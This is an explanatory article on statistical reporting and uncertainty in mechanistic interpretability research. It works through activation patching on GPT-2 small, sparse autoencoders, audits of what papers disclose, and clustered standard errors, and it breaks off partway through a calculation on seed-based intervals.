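# Statistical reporting and uncertainty in mechanistic interpretability experiments

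## What an interpretability experiment measures and what can vary

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the procedures a network learns, and they rarely know what those procedures are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes much of this work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into components, propose what each component does, and test the proposal.

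An interpretability experiment produces numbers that depend on the researcher's choice of example sentences, method of altering them, score and settings. Different choices may give a different answer, and statistical reporting states how different it could be. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, complain that work on circuits, one of the field's main products, seldom includes such reporting.

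### From one sentence to a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, using incomplete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary". The paper calls this task indirect object identification (IOI) because the model has to identify the person who receives the drink.

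GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. An attention head is a unit that moves information from one word's position to another's. It adds its output, a list of numbers, to a running total that later layers take as input. Researchers call these internal numbers activations. After the last layer, the model computes a score called a logit for every word in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

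The usual measurement for this sentence is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the natural logarithm of the probability of "Mary" divided by the probability of "John", so the two names are equally likely when the difference is 0, and "Mary" is about 20 times as likely when it is 3.

Activation patching uses this measurement to identify which heads matter. It replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs of the model. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

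In the first run the model processes the original sentence, and the researcher saves the activations. The logit difference is 3. The second run uses an altered prompt, the counterfactual input: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", and the difference, still Mary minus John, is −3. In the third run the model processes the altered sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the output of a single head with the output that head had in the first run. Everything downstream then computes as normal. Suppose the difference comes out at −1.5. The score for that head is

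(patched − counterfactual) / (original − counterfactual) = (−1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.25.

A score of 0 means that the patch restored nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original answer. A single patching experiment yields only one score, for one head on one pair of sentences.

Researchers can also reverse the procedure by patching an activation from the altered sentence into the run on the original. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first direction denoising and the reverse noising, and they stress that the two are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Suppose two heads both carry "Mary" to the end of the sentence, and either one is sufficient. Denoising identifies both heads, but noising them one at a time changes nothing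 because the other head still supplies the name. A researcher who ran only the noising test would conclude that neither head mattered.

To get from here to a published figure, the researcher repeats the measurement over several hundred sentences, averages, and does the same for the other 143 heads. The result is a grid of 12 by 12 coloured squares. With 500 sentences, 72,000 patched runs lie behind those 144 squares. Next comes a rule for deciding which squares count. Zhang and Nanda, for instance, count a head as detected if its effect lies two standard deviations from the mean effect. (That standard deviation is a spread among heads. It carries no information about how far any one square would shift on a new set of sentences.)

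To work out the arrows, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a finer variant of patching that replaces only the signal passing directly from one head to a chosen destination. They started at the output, found the heads that act on it directly, then looked for the heads that act on those, and so on back towards the input. They also examined which words each head attends to, and gave groups of heads names such as "Name Mover Heads". Their published diagram shows the groups as boxes with arrows between them, but leaves out the sentences and averages it was based on.

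Such a diagram depicts a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. To check the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of every head outside it with averages over sentences with three unrelated names, then compared the remaining logit difference with the full model's. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely the two match. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) treat "circuit" as an operational term because what counts as one depends on how researchers divide up the model, select connections and measure faithfulness.

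### Dictionaries and probes

Heads and neurons are convenient units, but they are often poor ones. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what it stands for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to find better units. It is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. At the last word of the Mary-and-John sentence, the activation in GPT-2 small's running total is a list of 768 numbers. The SAE approximates that list as

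h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where each d is a direction in the dictionary and most of the z values are zero. In the standard version, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute z values. A larger λ leaves fewer of them active.

Each learned unit is called a latent. The word "feature" is better kept for a direction that the model itself is thought to use, because whether latents match such directions is often the question being studied. Researchers usually name a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. If a latent activated on the second "John" and on repeated names in other texts, someone might label it "repeated name". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies SAEs to this task, looking in GPT-2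 small's activations for signs of the prompts the model gets wrong.

A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier, often linear, that is trained to predict a chosen property from the activations. For the running example, a researcher could collect activations at the final "to" from thousands of sentences, label each by whether the recipient is the first or the second person named, and train the probe to predict the label. Its accuracy on fresh sentences shows whether the information is present. Barez and colleagues stress that it does not show whether the model uses that information, which may well have no effect on later layers.

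### What could have been different

Researchers could have set up each of these experiments differently. In the table, a seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as a network's starting weights or the order of its training data. A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses, rather than one learned from data.

| Ingredient | A different choice in the example | Claim in doubt if the result moves |
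|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Other names, places or sentence patterns | The score holds for indirect-object sentences in general |
| Counterfactual input | A different giver, three new names, random noise | The head has the specific job in its label |
| Seed of the tool | New starting weights for the SAE or probe | This latent or direction is one the model itself uses |
| Seed of the model | GPT-2 small trained again from scratch | Models of this kind solve the task this way |
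| Hyperparameters | Another cut-off, dictionary size or penalty | These parts, and no others, make up the mechanism |
| Metric | Probability or accuracy in place of logit difference | This head matters more than that one |
| Hardware | The same code and seed on another graphics processor | A rerun will return the same figures |

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and items. Another draw from the same templates would give a slightly different average result. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat a patching score as a random variable. The quantity of interest is its average over all the sentence pairs that could have been drawn, which the experiment only estimates. Changing the templates matters more, because the average then describes a different population of sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching results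 don't support claims about behaviour on prompts that weren't used.

*Counterfactual inputs.* The choice of counterfactual input determines what the experiment measures, because patching can only detect the effects of differences between the two sentences. Suppose the original is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" alters both who receives the drink and whether that person was named first or second. Using "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" also changes the recipient but still names the recipient first, so a head that tracks only position would show no effect. If Alice gives the drink instead, no name repeats, and the comparison identifies components that depend on repetition. All three choices are reasonable, and a head can score high on one and near zero on another without any error in the experiment.

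Training an SAE involves random choices, as does finding circuits with methods that learn by optimisation which connections to keep, but ordinary patching with fixed sentences does not. One seed may control several of these choices. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) uses the same seed to set the SAE's starting weights and to select the data samples for training and evaluation, so changing the seed changes both.

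How much a change of seed matters depends on the claim. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, warn against treating a dictionary as a complete list of the features the model uses, which is the interpretation most vulnerable to a change of seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, distinguish claims about an individual latent from claims about a subspace, meaning all the directions that a group of latents can produce in combination. A claim about an individual latent could fail under a new seed while a claim about the subspace still holds.

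When a model is retrained with a different seed, head 9 of layer 9 need not match the head with the same number in the new copy, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Researchers therefore have to compare heads across the two models by what the heads do. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) discusses when a mechanism found in one model should carry over to another.

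*Hyperparameters and metrics.* The hyperparameters include the cut-off for counting a head as part of the circuit and, less obviously, whether to take a mean or a median over sentences and whether to run every patch or estimate the scores from gradients (attribution patching). The choice of metric also affects the result. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" and leaves the other logits alone. The logit difference rises by 2 whatever the starting point, but the probability of "Mary" might rise from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 30% to 76%. A head that raises both names' logits equally has no effect on the logit difference but does raise the probability of "Mary". Accuracy doesn't change unless the top answer changes.

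*Hardware.* Different processors can add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently. The discrepancies are tiny at first, but a training procedure can enlarge them, and a head close to the cut-off may fall on the other side. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) attributes differences between same-seed runs on two graphics processors to steps in which the software computes a set of directions or searches for one by optimisation.

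### Spread, error and repetition

For one head with 500 scores, one for each sentence, the standard deviation measures how much the individual scores vary. The standard error estimates how much their average would vary if the researcher kept drawing new sets of 500 sentences. Using more sentences leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged but shrinks the standard error, which halves when the number of sentences quadruples. With 500 independent sentences, the standard error is about 22 times smaller than the standard deviation, so an error bar is close to useless without a label saying which of the two it shows.

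A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, built by a method that covers the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. Over many experiments, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value, but nobody can tell from a single interval whether it does.

The bootstrap helps estimate these quantities for circuits, which lack the simple formulas that averages have. The researcher draws 500 sentences at random from the original 500, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then reruns the whole analysis on the new set, from the scores to the finished circuit. Méloux and colleagues do this 100 times to see how much the circuit changes.

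All of this describes only the part of the experiment that varied. An experiment that tests one trained model on 500 sentences has a sample size of 500 for claims about sentences, but only one for claims about models.

It also describes only random error, which raises some results and lowers others, and so averages out as the sample grows. Systematic error shifts results in the same direction each time. For example, the denoising run described earlier started from a logit difference of −3. A patch that merely scrambled the model, leaving it with no preference between the names, would bring the difference to 0 and score 0.5, as though it had restored half the answer. Testing the patch on ten thousand sentences would give the same 0.5 with a very narrow interval around it.

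Backup heads produce the opposite bias. When a researcher disables the main head, they take over part of its function, which makes the main head look less important than it is. Using random noise as the counterfactual input may also bias the scores. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into a state unlike any that ordinary text produces, and if so, the scores partly reflect a malfunction. Researchers can address each of these biases by changing the method, for example by checking the two logits separately, disabling several heads together, or replacing noise with a real sentence.

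Several circuits may satisfy every test equally well, so that even unlimited data would not single one out. Méloux and colleagues call this non-identifiability and distinguish it from the instability caused by small samples or rough approximations. Makou and colleagues point out that two circuits with different connections may also perform the same computation, so a difference between circuit diagrams does not by itself show that there are two mechanisms.

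Reproduction means rerunning a study's original code on its original data. It can reveal missing settings, a mistake in a table or a dependence on hardware, but it doesn't reveal systematic error, because the same counterfactual sentences produce the same bias. Replication means testing the claim again with new data, models or code, and what it tests depends on which of these are new. Drawing new names for the old templates and retraining GPT-2 small are both attempts at replication, but only retraining tests whether the circuit exists in more than one model.

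## What published papers disclose

Nobody appears to have counted how often mechanistic interpretability papers report seeds, error bars or confidence intervals. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) criticize the field for having no widely enforced standards for auditing experiments. They list hand-picked examples and missing null baselines among its pitfalls. A null baseline is the same analysis run where there should be nothing to find, such as on a model with random weights. They do not estimate how many papers have these problems.

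Two audits from 2026 come closest to covering statistical reporting, but they assess whether papers claim more than their methods can support. A paper with one seed and no error bars could pass either audit.

### Assumptions behind causal claims

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold before a causal conclusion follows from an experiment. If one of these assumptions is false, the resulting error is systematic. In the Mary-and-John example, patching one head restored a quarter of the logit difference, which shows that changing this head changes the output. To claim that a circuit containing the head is the mechanism, a researcher must also assume that the patch did not activate a parallel route that is normally idle (pathway exclusivity), that the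 circuit covers every route that matters (circuit completeness), and that the logit difference captures the behaviour in question. SAE studies need other assumptions, such as that the dictionary contains the model's own directions and not one of many equally good alternatives.

Lin and Liu chose ten papers to cover circuits, SAEs, probing and causal abstraction (testing whether a network's internals match a simpler causal model). One coder answered four questions about each paper. The last two columns of the table come from a second exercise, in which two people coded 30 papers.

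| Question | Answers for the ten papers | Raw agreement (30 papers) | Cohen's kappa (30 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the abstract claim? | 2 explicitly causal without a stated basis, 8 implicitly causal | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the text state identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all | 57% | 0.26 |
| Is there a falsifiability test? | 0 yes, 3 a sensitivity analysis only, 7 neither | 77% | 0.52 |
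| Does a validation metric stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no | 77% | 0.43 |

A validation metric is a score such as faithfulness. Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification received a "yes" on the last question because Lin and Liu read it as offering the circuit's scores as causal support without separately explaining why a circuit with those scores must be the one the model uses. Both papers with a "no" critique methods. One of them, by Makelov and colleagues, showed that patching can produce the expected change through a direction the behaviour may not depend on.

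Some of the zeros overstate the problem. Lin and Liu borrowed the dedicated section from econometrics, where authors routinely state their identification strategy at the start, so its absence is unsurprising in a field without that convention. The four papers with no statement of any kind are better evidence of a gap. The zero for falsifiability is also debatable. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness check could have failed, so many readers would call it a test. It doesn't count only if a test must target an identification assumption.

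*The larger sample.* For the 30 papers, the two coders worked independently from the title, abstract, method family, venue and year. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On the question about assumptions, the coders agreed on 57% of papers. Given how often each coder used each label, they would have agreed on about 42% by chance, so kappa is (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.26. A related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, pools the two coders' labels before calculating chance agreement, and is only 0.14. Alpha drops below kappa when one coder uses a label more freely than the other. That fits Lin and Liu's account that the coders disagreed over whether an informal remark about limitations counts as partial disclosure.

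Neither coder found a section dedicated to assumptions in any of the 30 papers. Lin and Liu counted 19 papers that used a validation metric in place of assumptions when they settled the coders' disagreements by a stricter rule, and 26 by a looser one. The 19 included all six SAE papers but only two of the seven on activation patching, where earlier work on misleading patches may have made authors more careful. Another coder's labels on the question about assumptions barely agreed with those from the stricter rule (kappa 0.08).

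The 0 out of 30 that Lin and Liu treat as their strongest result is almost no evidence, because an abstract cannot show whether the paper has a particular section. Only the ten-paper audit, in which the coder searched the main texts, provides relevant evidence.

Even a full reading of 30 randomly chosen papers would leave room for doubt. If a share p of all papers had such a section, the chance of drawing 30 without one would be (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 2.5%, the upper tail of a two-sided 95% interval, gives

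p = 1 − 0.025^(1/30) ≈ 0.12.

A true rate of 12% would be compatible with finding none. The same calculation for ten papers gives an upper bound of 31%. Neither bound applies to this audit, because the formula assumes a random sample of the whole literature and Lin and Liu picked papers to span methods and venues. They say the ten papers cannot support an estimate of prevalence.

Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists. The abstract should state whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association. If the claim is causal, the abstract should name the identification strategy, which is the reasoning that leads from the experiment to the cause. A numbered section in the main text should give each assumption, why the authors find it plausible and what evidence supports it. For each core assumption, the authors should supply a test, a sensitivity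 analysis or a statement of what finding would count against it. They should also discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. In a paper on indirect object identification, the numbered section would list circuit completeness, pathway exclusivity and the suitability of the logit difference, and the authors would have to test the first two.

Some researchers regard interpretability as engineering and see no need for the norm. Lin and Liu reply that these researchers are free to drop the causal vocabulary. A harder objection is that authors would paste in boilerplate, and the record of existing checklists, described below, gives some reason to expect this. The norm also doesn't address random error, since a paper could meet all five requirements after training one SAE once.

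*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examines 186 claims from 50 papers, which were read in full. It places each claim on a three-rung ladder: association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. It then compares the rung the method can reach with the rung the wording implies. For example, a probe reaches the first rung, but the statement that a model "encodes" a property sits on the third.

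Joshi and colleagues could score 185 claims, and 99 of them (53.5%) used wording stronger than their method supported. The 95% interval runs from 44% to 63%. They calculated it by resampling whole papers, because claims from the same paper share authors and habits of phrasing and so are not independent. They coded conventional phrases strictly, counting "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists. Without the cases that rested only on such phrases, the share drops to 47%.

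Seven language models each classified every claim and agreed moderately on the rung implied by the wording (alpha 0.56), though models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction. Joshi and colleagues also did not draw the 50 papers at random, so the interval understates the uncertainty.

### Older counts from wider fields

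Researchers have counted statistical reporting in machine learning more broadly. These counts are now history, and none of them isolates mechanistic interpretability.

Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, searched the text of all 194 papers accepted at ICLR 2017, a deep-learning conference. Eleven contained the phrase "confidence interval", and another eleven contained terms from hypothesis testing such as "p-value" or "t-test". Together these made up 11% of the papers, while 174 papers had a section heading containing the word "experiment". Bajgar and colleagues caution that the count may be an upper bound, since a paper can mention a method without using it. The search could also miss papers that do report uncertainty, because a table of means and standard deviations need not contain any of these phrases.

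Publishing only the best score from several training runs overstates a network's typical performance. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. One image classifier's scores had a standard deviation of 0.67 percentage points across repeated training runs. Reporting the highest of ten test scores would therefore add about one point, which is more than the median improvement of 0.86 points between successive published results on the same dataset. Readers cannot correct for this unless they know the number of runs.

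Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, sampled 200 papers from conferences held between 2017 and 2021, of which 195 evaluated a model. Only 26 papers (13%) reported uncertainty, whether as error bars, confidence intervals or variation across runs, and 31 reported significance tests. The figures varied widely by venue. At MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, 10 of 25 papers reported some form of error bar, compared with 6 of 73 at CVPR, the main computer vision conference, where none reported significance. At ACL, a language conference, 24 of 97 papers reported significance but only 10 had error bars. Because neighbouring fields differ this much, the 13% is not a reliable guide to interpretability papers.

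*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced methods for explainable AI, an older and wider field than mechanistic interpretability that aims to make model decisions understandable. A third (33%) supported their method only with anecdotal evidence, typically a few persuasive examples, though this share fell over the period. Of the 312 papers, 58% included quantitative evaluation and 22% included user studies, with some counted under both. A paper would count as quantitative even if it reported only a single faithfulness score with no interval.

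Estimates of how many papers include a user study also depend on the counting method. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found a rate of 0.7%, about a thirtieth of the earlier figure. Suh and colleagues began with 18,254 papers and examined only the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", of which 128 had tested explanations on people. This search missed any paper that described its user study only in the main text. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error in their search would raise the rate to only 7%, but Nauta and colleagues found three times that by reading papers from twelve leading conferences. The two collections differ, so the search terms may not explain the whole gap.

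### What a checklist "Yes" can mean

Conference checklists could provide data on interpretability papers, since authors have to declare whether they report uncertainty. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has used one since 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that in the first year, authors judged error bars not applicable to their results in 36% of submitted papers, although they said they had clearly defined their metrics and statistics in 87%.

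The item now covers whether the paper reports suitable and correctly defined error bars, or other appropriate information about statistical significance. Under the guidelines, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces, authors can answer "Yes" if error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests accompany at least the experiments that support the main claims. Authors should name the source of variation, such as the starting weights or the split between training and test data, explain the calculation, and say whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. The version in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* adds that they should state assumptions such as normally distributed errors. If nobody has checked that assumption, they should preferably report a bar of two standard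 errors or deviations rather than a 96% confidence interval.

This guidance is sensible, but it does not prescribe which source of variation to measure or how many repetitions to run. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) justifies its "Yes" with a mean and standard deviation over three seeds. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), three is the minimum that can support a breakdown of variance by source, and the resulting estimates are imprecise. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), on automatically written descriptions of latents, answers "Yes" because one table of reliability coefficients includes confidence intervals. *Rollout Cards* (2026), a paper on AI agents, answers "Yes" without error bars because its experiment regrades existing outputs by a fixed procedure, which involves no randomness. That justification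 is reasonable, but a count of "Yes" answers would not distinguish this paper from the two that report standard deviations or confidence intervals.

An interval can also come from resampling one test set. *PaperCritic* (2026) trains a small language model to judge the soundness of scientific papers, and discloses that it reports single runs. On 100 test papers, the model beats Claude Opus 5 by 6.0 points on a combined accuracy score, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 11.8 from bootstrapping those papers. The interval accounts only for the choice of test papers, not for variation between training runs. If retraining changed the score with a standard deviation of only about one point, an interval that accounted for both would include zero.

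A plain "No" on a reporting checklist can be useful when it lets readers know exactly what is missing. *MSAR* (2026), a paper on forecasting time series, answers "No" in its checklist and explains that the results are point estimates and that the researchers did not measure variation across seeds.

Papers may disclose important details far from the checklist. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested whether the attention heads it had identified were special by comparing them with randomly chosen heads from the same layers, selected with a single seed. An appendix repeats the comparison with eight more seeds. For OLMo 1B, the original result was at the median of a narrow spread (standard deviation 0.40 percentage points). For Pythia 1B, the choice of seed accounted for most of an unexpectedly large effect. The extra seeds were needed to show that a single seed was adequate for OLMo 1B but misleading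 for Pythia 1B.

### Designing a census

A definitive count of what papers disclose would start with a sampling frame, the list of papers to draw from. A keyword search of titles, the obvious way to build one, misses relevant papers. For example, Nauta and colleagues' search for titles containing variants of "explain" and "interpret" would miss *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, which is clearly in the field. A list restricted to conferences would omit the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series in which the AI company Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability work.

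A survey of papers can estimate how much of the relevant literature its search missed. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate language models, randomly sampled 9,815 of about 133,000 records on related topics that its search had not returned. From the eligible papers in that sample, it estimated that the search had captured about 60% of the relevant literature (95% interval 57% to 63%). An interpretability census could check its search the same way, then draw papers at random within each year and method family. With 200 papers, a rate near 30% would have an interval of roughly six percentage points on either side.

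Coders would need the full text, including appendices. Nauta and colleagues left appendices out, a rule that would miss the eight extra seeds in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. For *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026), all the researchers first coded the same paper and refined their definitions. Two of them then read every paper independently and resolved their differences. Language models make larger samples practical, but their coding needs checking. In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026), an audit of 91 papers on trading with language models, software confirmed that each code pointed to a real passage. This check doesn't show that the model understood the passage, and a second pass over 18 papers found disagreement on about one in ten for the more subjective questions.

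The census needs at least four codes for uncertainty reporting, because a single yes-or-no code would repeat the checklist's mistake. Each code records how many values the researchers tried, what measure of spread they gave and whether that measure applies to the main claim.

| Code | What the coder looks for | When it does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Number of sentences and of templates, and which of the two the interval covers | The claim concerns only the inputs tested |
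| Tool seeds | Number of SAEs, probes or circuit searches run with different random choices | The method makes no random choices, as in patching with fixed sentences |
| Model seeds | Number of copies of the model trained from scratch | The claim concerns one released model |
| Settings | Cut-offs, penalties and counterfactual inputs tried, and how far the result moved | The analysis leaves nothing to choose, which is rare |

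The last column determines which studies count in the denominator. A patching study has no tool seeds to report, so counting their absence as a failure would make the field look worse than it is. Letting authors decide what applies to them could reproduce the 36% figure. Coders also need to distinguish "ran once" from "does not say", because a paper that doesn't report the number of runs may have done one or twenty.

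Deciding definitions in advance guards against adjusting them to the result, but a definition can turn out to be too narrow. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* defined a paper's headline result so narrowly that two of its planned tests had too few papers. Because it had preregistered that definition, it did not report a looser one.

Even a perfect census would measure only what authors wrote down. If a team trained ten SAEs and described the best as though it were the only one, anyone classifying the paper would record a single seed. Running the code can expose some problems that reading the paper cannot, and *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) takes that approach with 30 pieces of interpretability research. But even this can't reveal discarded runs unless someone kept the logs.

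## Stating the claim and calculating an interval

Suppose a researcher runs GPT-2 small on 1,000 sentences like the one about Mary and John and gets an average logit difference of 3.0, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Whether the 3.0 needs an interval depends on what the researcher uses it to describe. It is exact for those 1,000 sentences, because the model returns the same logits every time (apart from rounding). A claim about other sentences of this kind needs an interval. A claim about other training runs of GPT-2 small also needs one, but that interval can't be calculated from a single model.

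### What the claim covers

People who test language models face the same choice. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy over the wider population of similar questions.

In patching, the researcher chooses the interventions as well as the inputs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, therefore writes every score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. One experiment used a digit classifier with a layer of 512 units and a simplified version that merged them into 256. Asiaee replaced some activations with those from another image, made the matching change in the simplified network, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. They agreed 98%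 of the time when a swap affected a tenth of the units on average, and 56% when it affected half. Both figures are correct for their own interventions, but even a narrow interval around 98% would not show that agreement drops to 56% when swaps affect more units.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, by Sean Trott, discusses claims that extend beyond one model. A researcher making such a claim has to define the population of models, which can differ in architecture, starting parameters and training data, and what it means for two models to have "the same" mechanism. Trott proposes five meanings, which the table applies to an attention head that attends to the previous word.

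| Axis | What the claim would be |
|---|---|
| Functional | Every model has a head that does this job |
| Developmental | The head appears after a similar amount of training |
| Positional | The head sits at a similar depth |
| Relational | The head connects to the same kinds of other heads |
| Configurational | The head's weights have a similar geometry |

Trott tested the developmental and positional claims on Pythia, a family of open models, using nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Heads that attend to the previous token (a token is a word or part of one) emerged at about the same point across seeds and sizes, after roughly 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens, so the claim "this head appears early in training" held when the seed changed. The claim "this head is in layer 3" did not hold, because in the smallest model these heads tended to form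 in layer 3 under some seeds and layer 4 under others. The functional claim is still open, because Trott measured where the heads attend and not what they contribute to the output.

Nine seeds can reveal that kind of disagreement, but they give only a rough estimate of how often a mechanism appears. Even if all nine runs developed it, the share of all possible runs that would do so could be as low as 66%, the value of p at which p⁹ = 0.025.

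Most developers release one trained model and no other seeds, which makes a general claim hard to check but, Trott argues, no less general. Trott adds that the problem is even worse because existing models are not a representative sample of the models that could exist. For small models, researchers can use Pythia or OLMo 2, and a study of where heads are located needs no checkpoints from earlier in training. For a large commercial model with a single seed, the sound option is to limit the claim to that model, and Trott agrees that generalizability is not a concern in that case.

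A researcher cannot calculate an interval for a claim about "language models generally", because there is no list of models from which to draw a random sample. The researcher can only report which models were tried and how they differed.

### Prompts that share a template

The simplest formula for the standard error of an average divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of measurements:

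SE = s / √n = 2.0 / √1,000 ≈ 0.063.

A 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 2.88 to 3.12. This is right if the 1,000 sentences are independent. Sentences made from 20 templates with 50 sets of names each are not independent, because an awkward template may lower all 50 of its scores together.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the usual source for this warning in work on language models. The remedy, clustered standard errors, comes from the social sciences. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage. On one such test, DROP, the naive standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34.

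How much clustering matters depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that lies between templates. Take ρ = 0.1. The total variance is 2.0² = 4.0, so 0.4 of it lies between templates and 3.6 within them. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the average. With m sentences per template,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9

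effective sample = 1,000 / 5.9 ≈ 169

SE = 0.063 × √5.9 ≈ 0.154.

Adding the two sources of variance, 0.4/20 + 3.6/1,000 = 0.0236, and taking the square root gives the same answer. This calculation also shows that using more templates reduces the standard error more than using more names per template. Doubling the number of names per template would lower it only to 0.148, but spreading the original 1,000 sentences over 40 templates would lower it to 0.117.

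With real data and templates of equal size, nobody has to estimate ρ. The researcher averages the 50 scores in each template, takes the standard deviation of the 20 averages and divides by √20. For unequal sizes, Miller gives a general formula,

SE = √[SE²(naive) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)],

where s̄ is the overall average and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different prompts from the same template. If scores in a template tend to be high together or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

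Data with clusters do not always need clustered standard errors. According to *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017), clustered errors assume that the population contains clusters beyond those in the sample. A researcher who only cares about these 20 templates can ignore the variance between them, which leaves a standard error of √(3.6/1,000) = 0.060.

| Claim | What a repeat would change | SE | 95% interval |
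|---|---|---|---|
| These 1,000 sentences | Nothing | 0 | 3.00 exactly |
| These 20 templates, any names | Names | 0.060 | 2.88 to 3.12 |
| Sentences of this kind, any wording | Templates and names | 0.154 | 2.68 to 3.32 |
| Models from this training recipe | Seed of the model | Unknown from one model | None |
| Language models generally | Architecture, data, seed | No random sample | None |

(The third interval uses a multiplier of 2.09 instead of 1.96, because it rests on only 20 template averages.)

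The correlation can be far higher than 0.1. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a ρ of about 0.74 for one small model on arithmetic problems made by filling templates with new details. At that level, the 1,000 sentences above would give about as much information as 27 independent ones. On tests of 100 problems, naive 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time when every problem had its own template, and 51% of the time when the problems came from 10 templates. Intervals made by resampling whole templates contained it 85% of the time with 10 templates and 93% with 20. The original study of indirect object identification used 15 templates, so even a clustered interval for that task may be somewhat too narrow.

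When templates are that scarce, Qiu recommends estimating ρ from earlier results or a pilot and widening the naive interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for single-attempt scores.

A paper can also report an interval for each of two claims. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) pools 1.62 million trials that involve only ten positions in the prompt. It reports one set of intervals for new trials and another from resampling the ten positions. The main comparisons hold under both.

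### A few seeds

Training runs are expensive, so samples of seeds are small. Say a team trains an SAE with three seeds, scores each from 0 to 1, and finds a standard deviation of 0.03. The half-width of the 95% interval is

t × s / √n = 4.30 × 0.03 / √3 ≈ 0.075.

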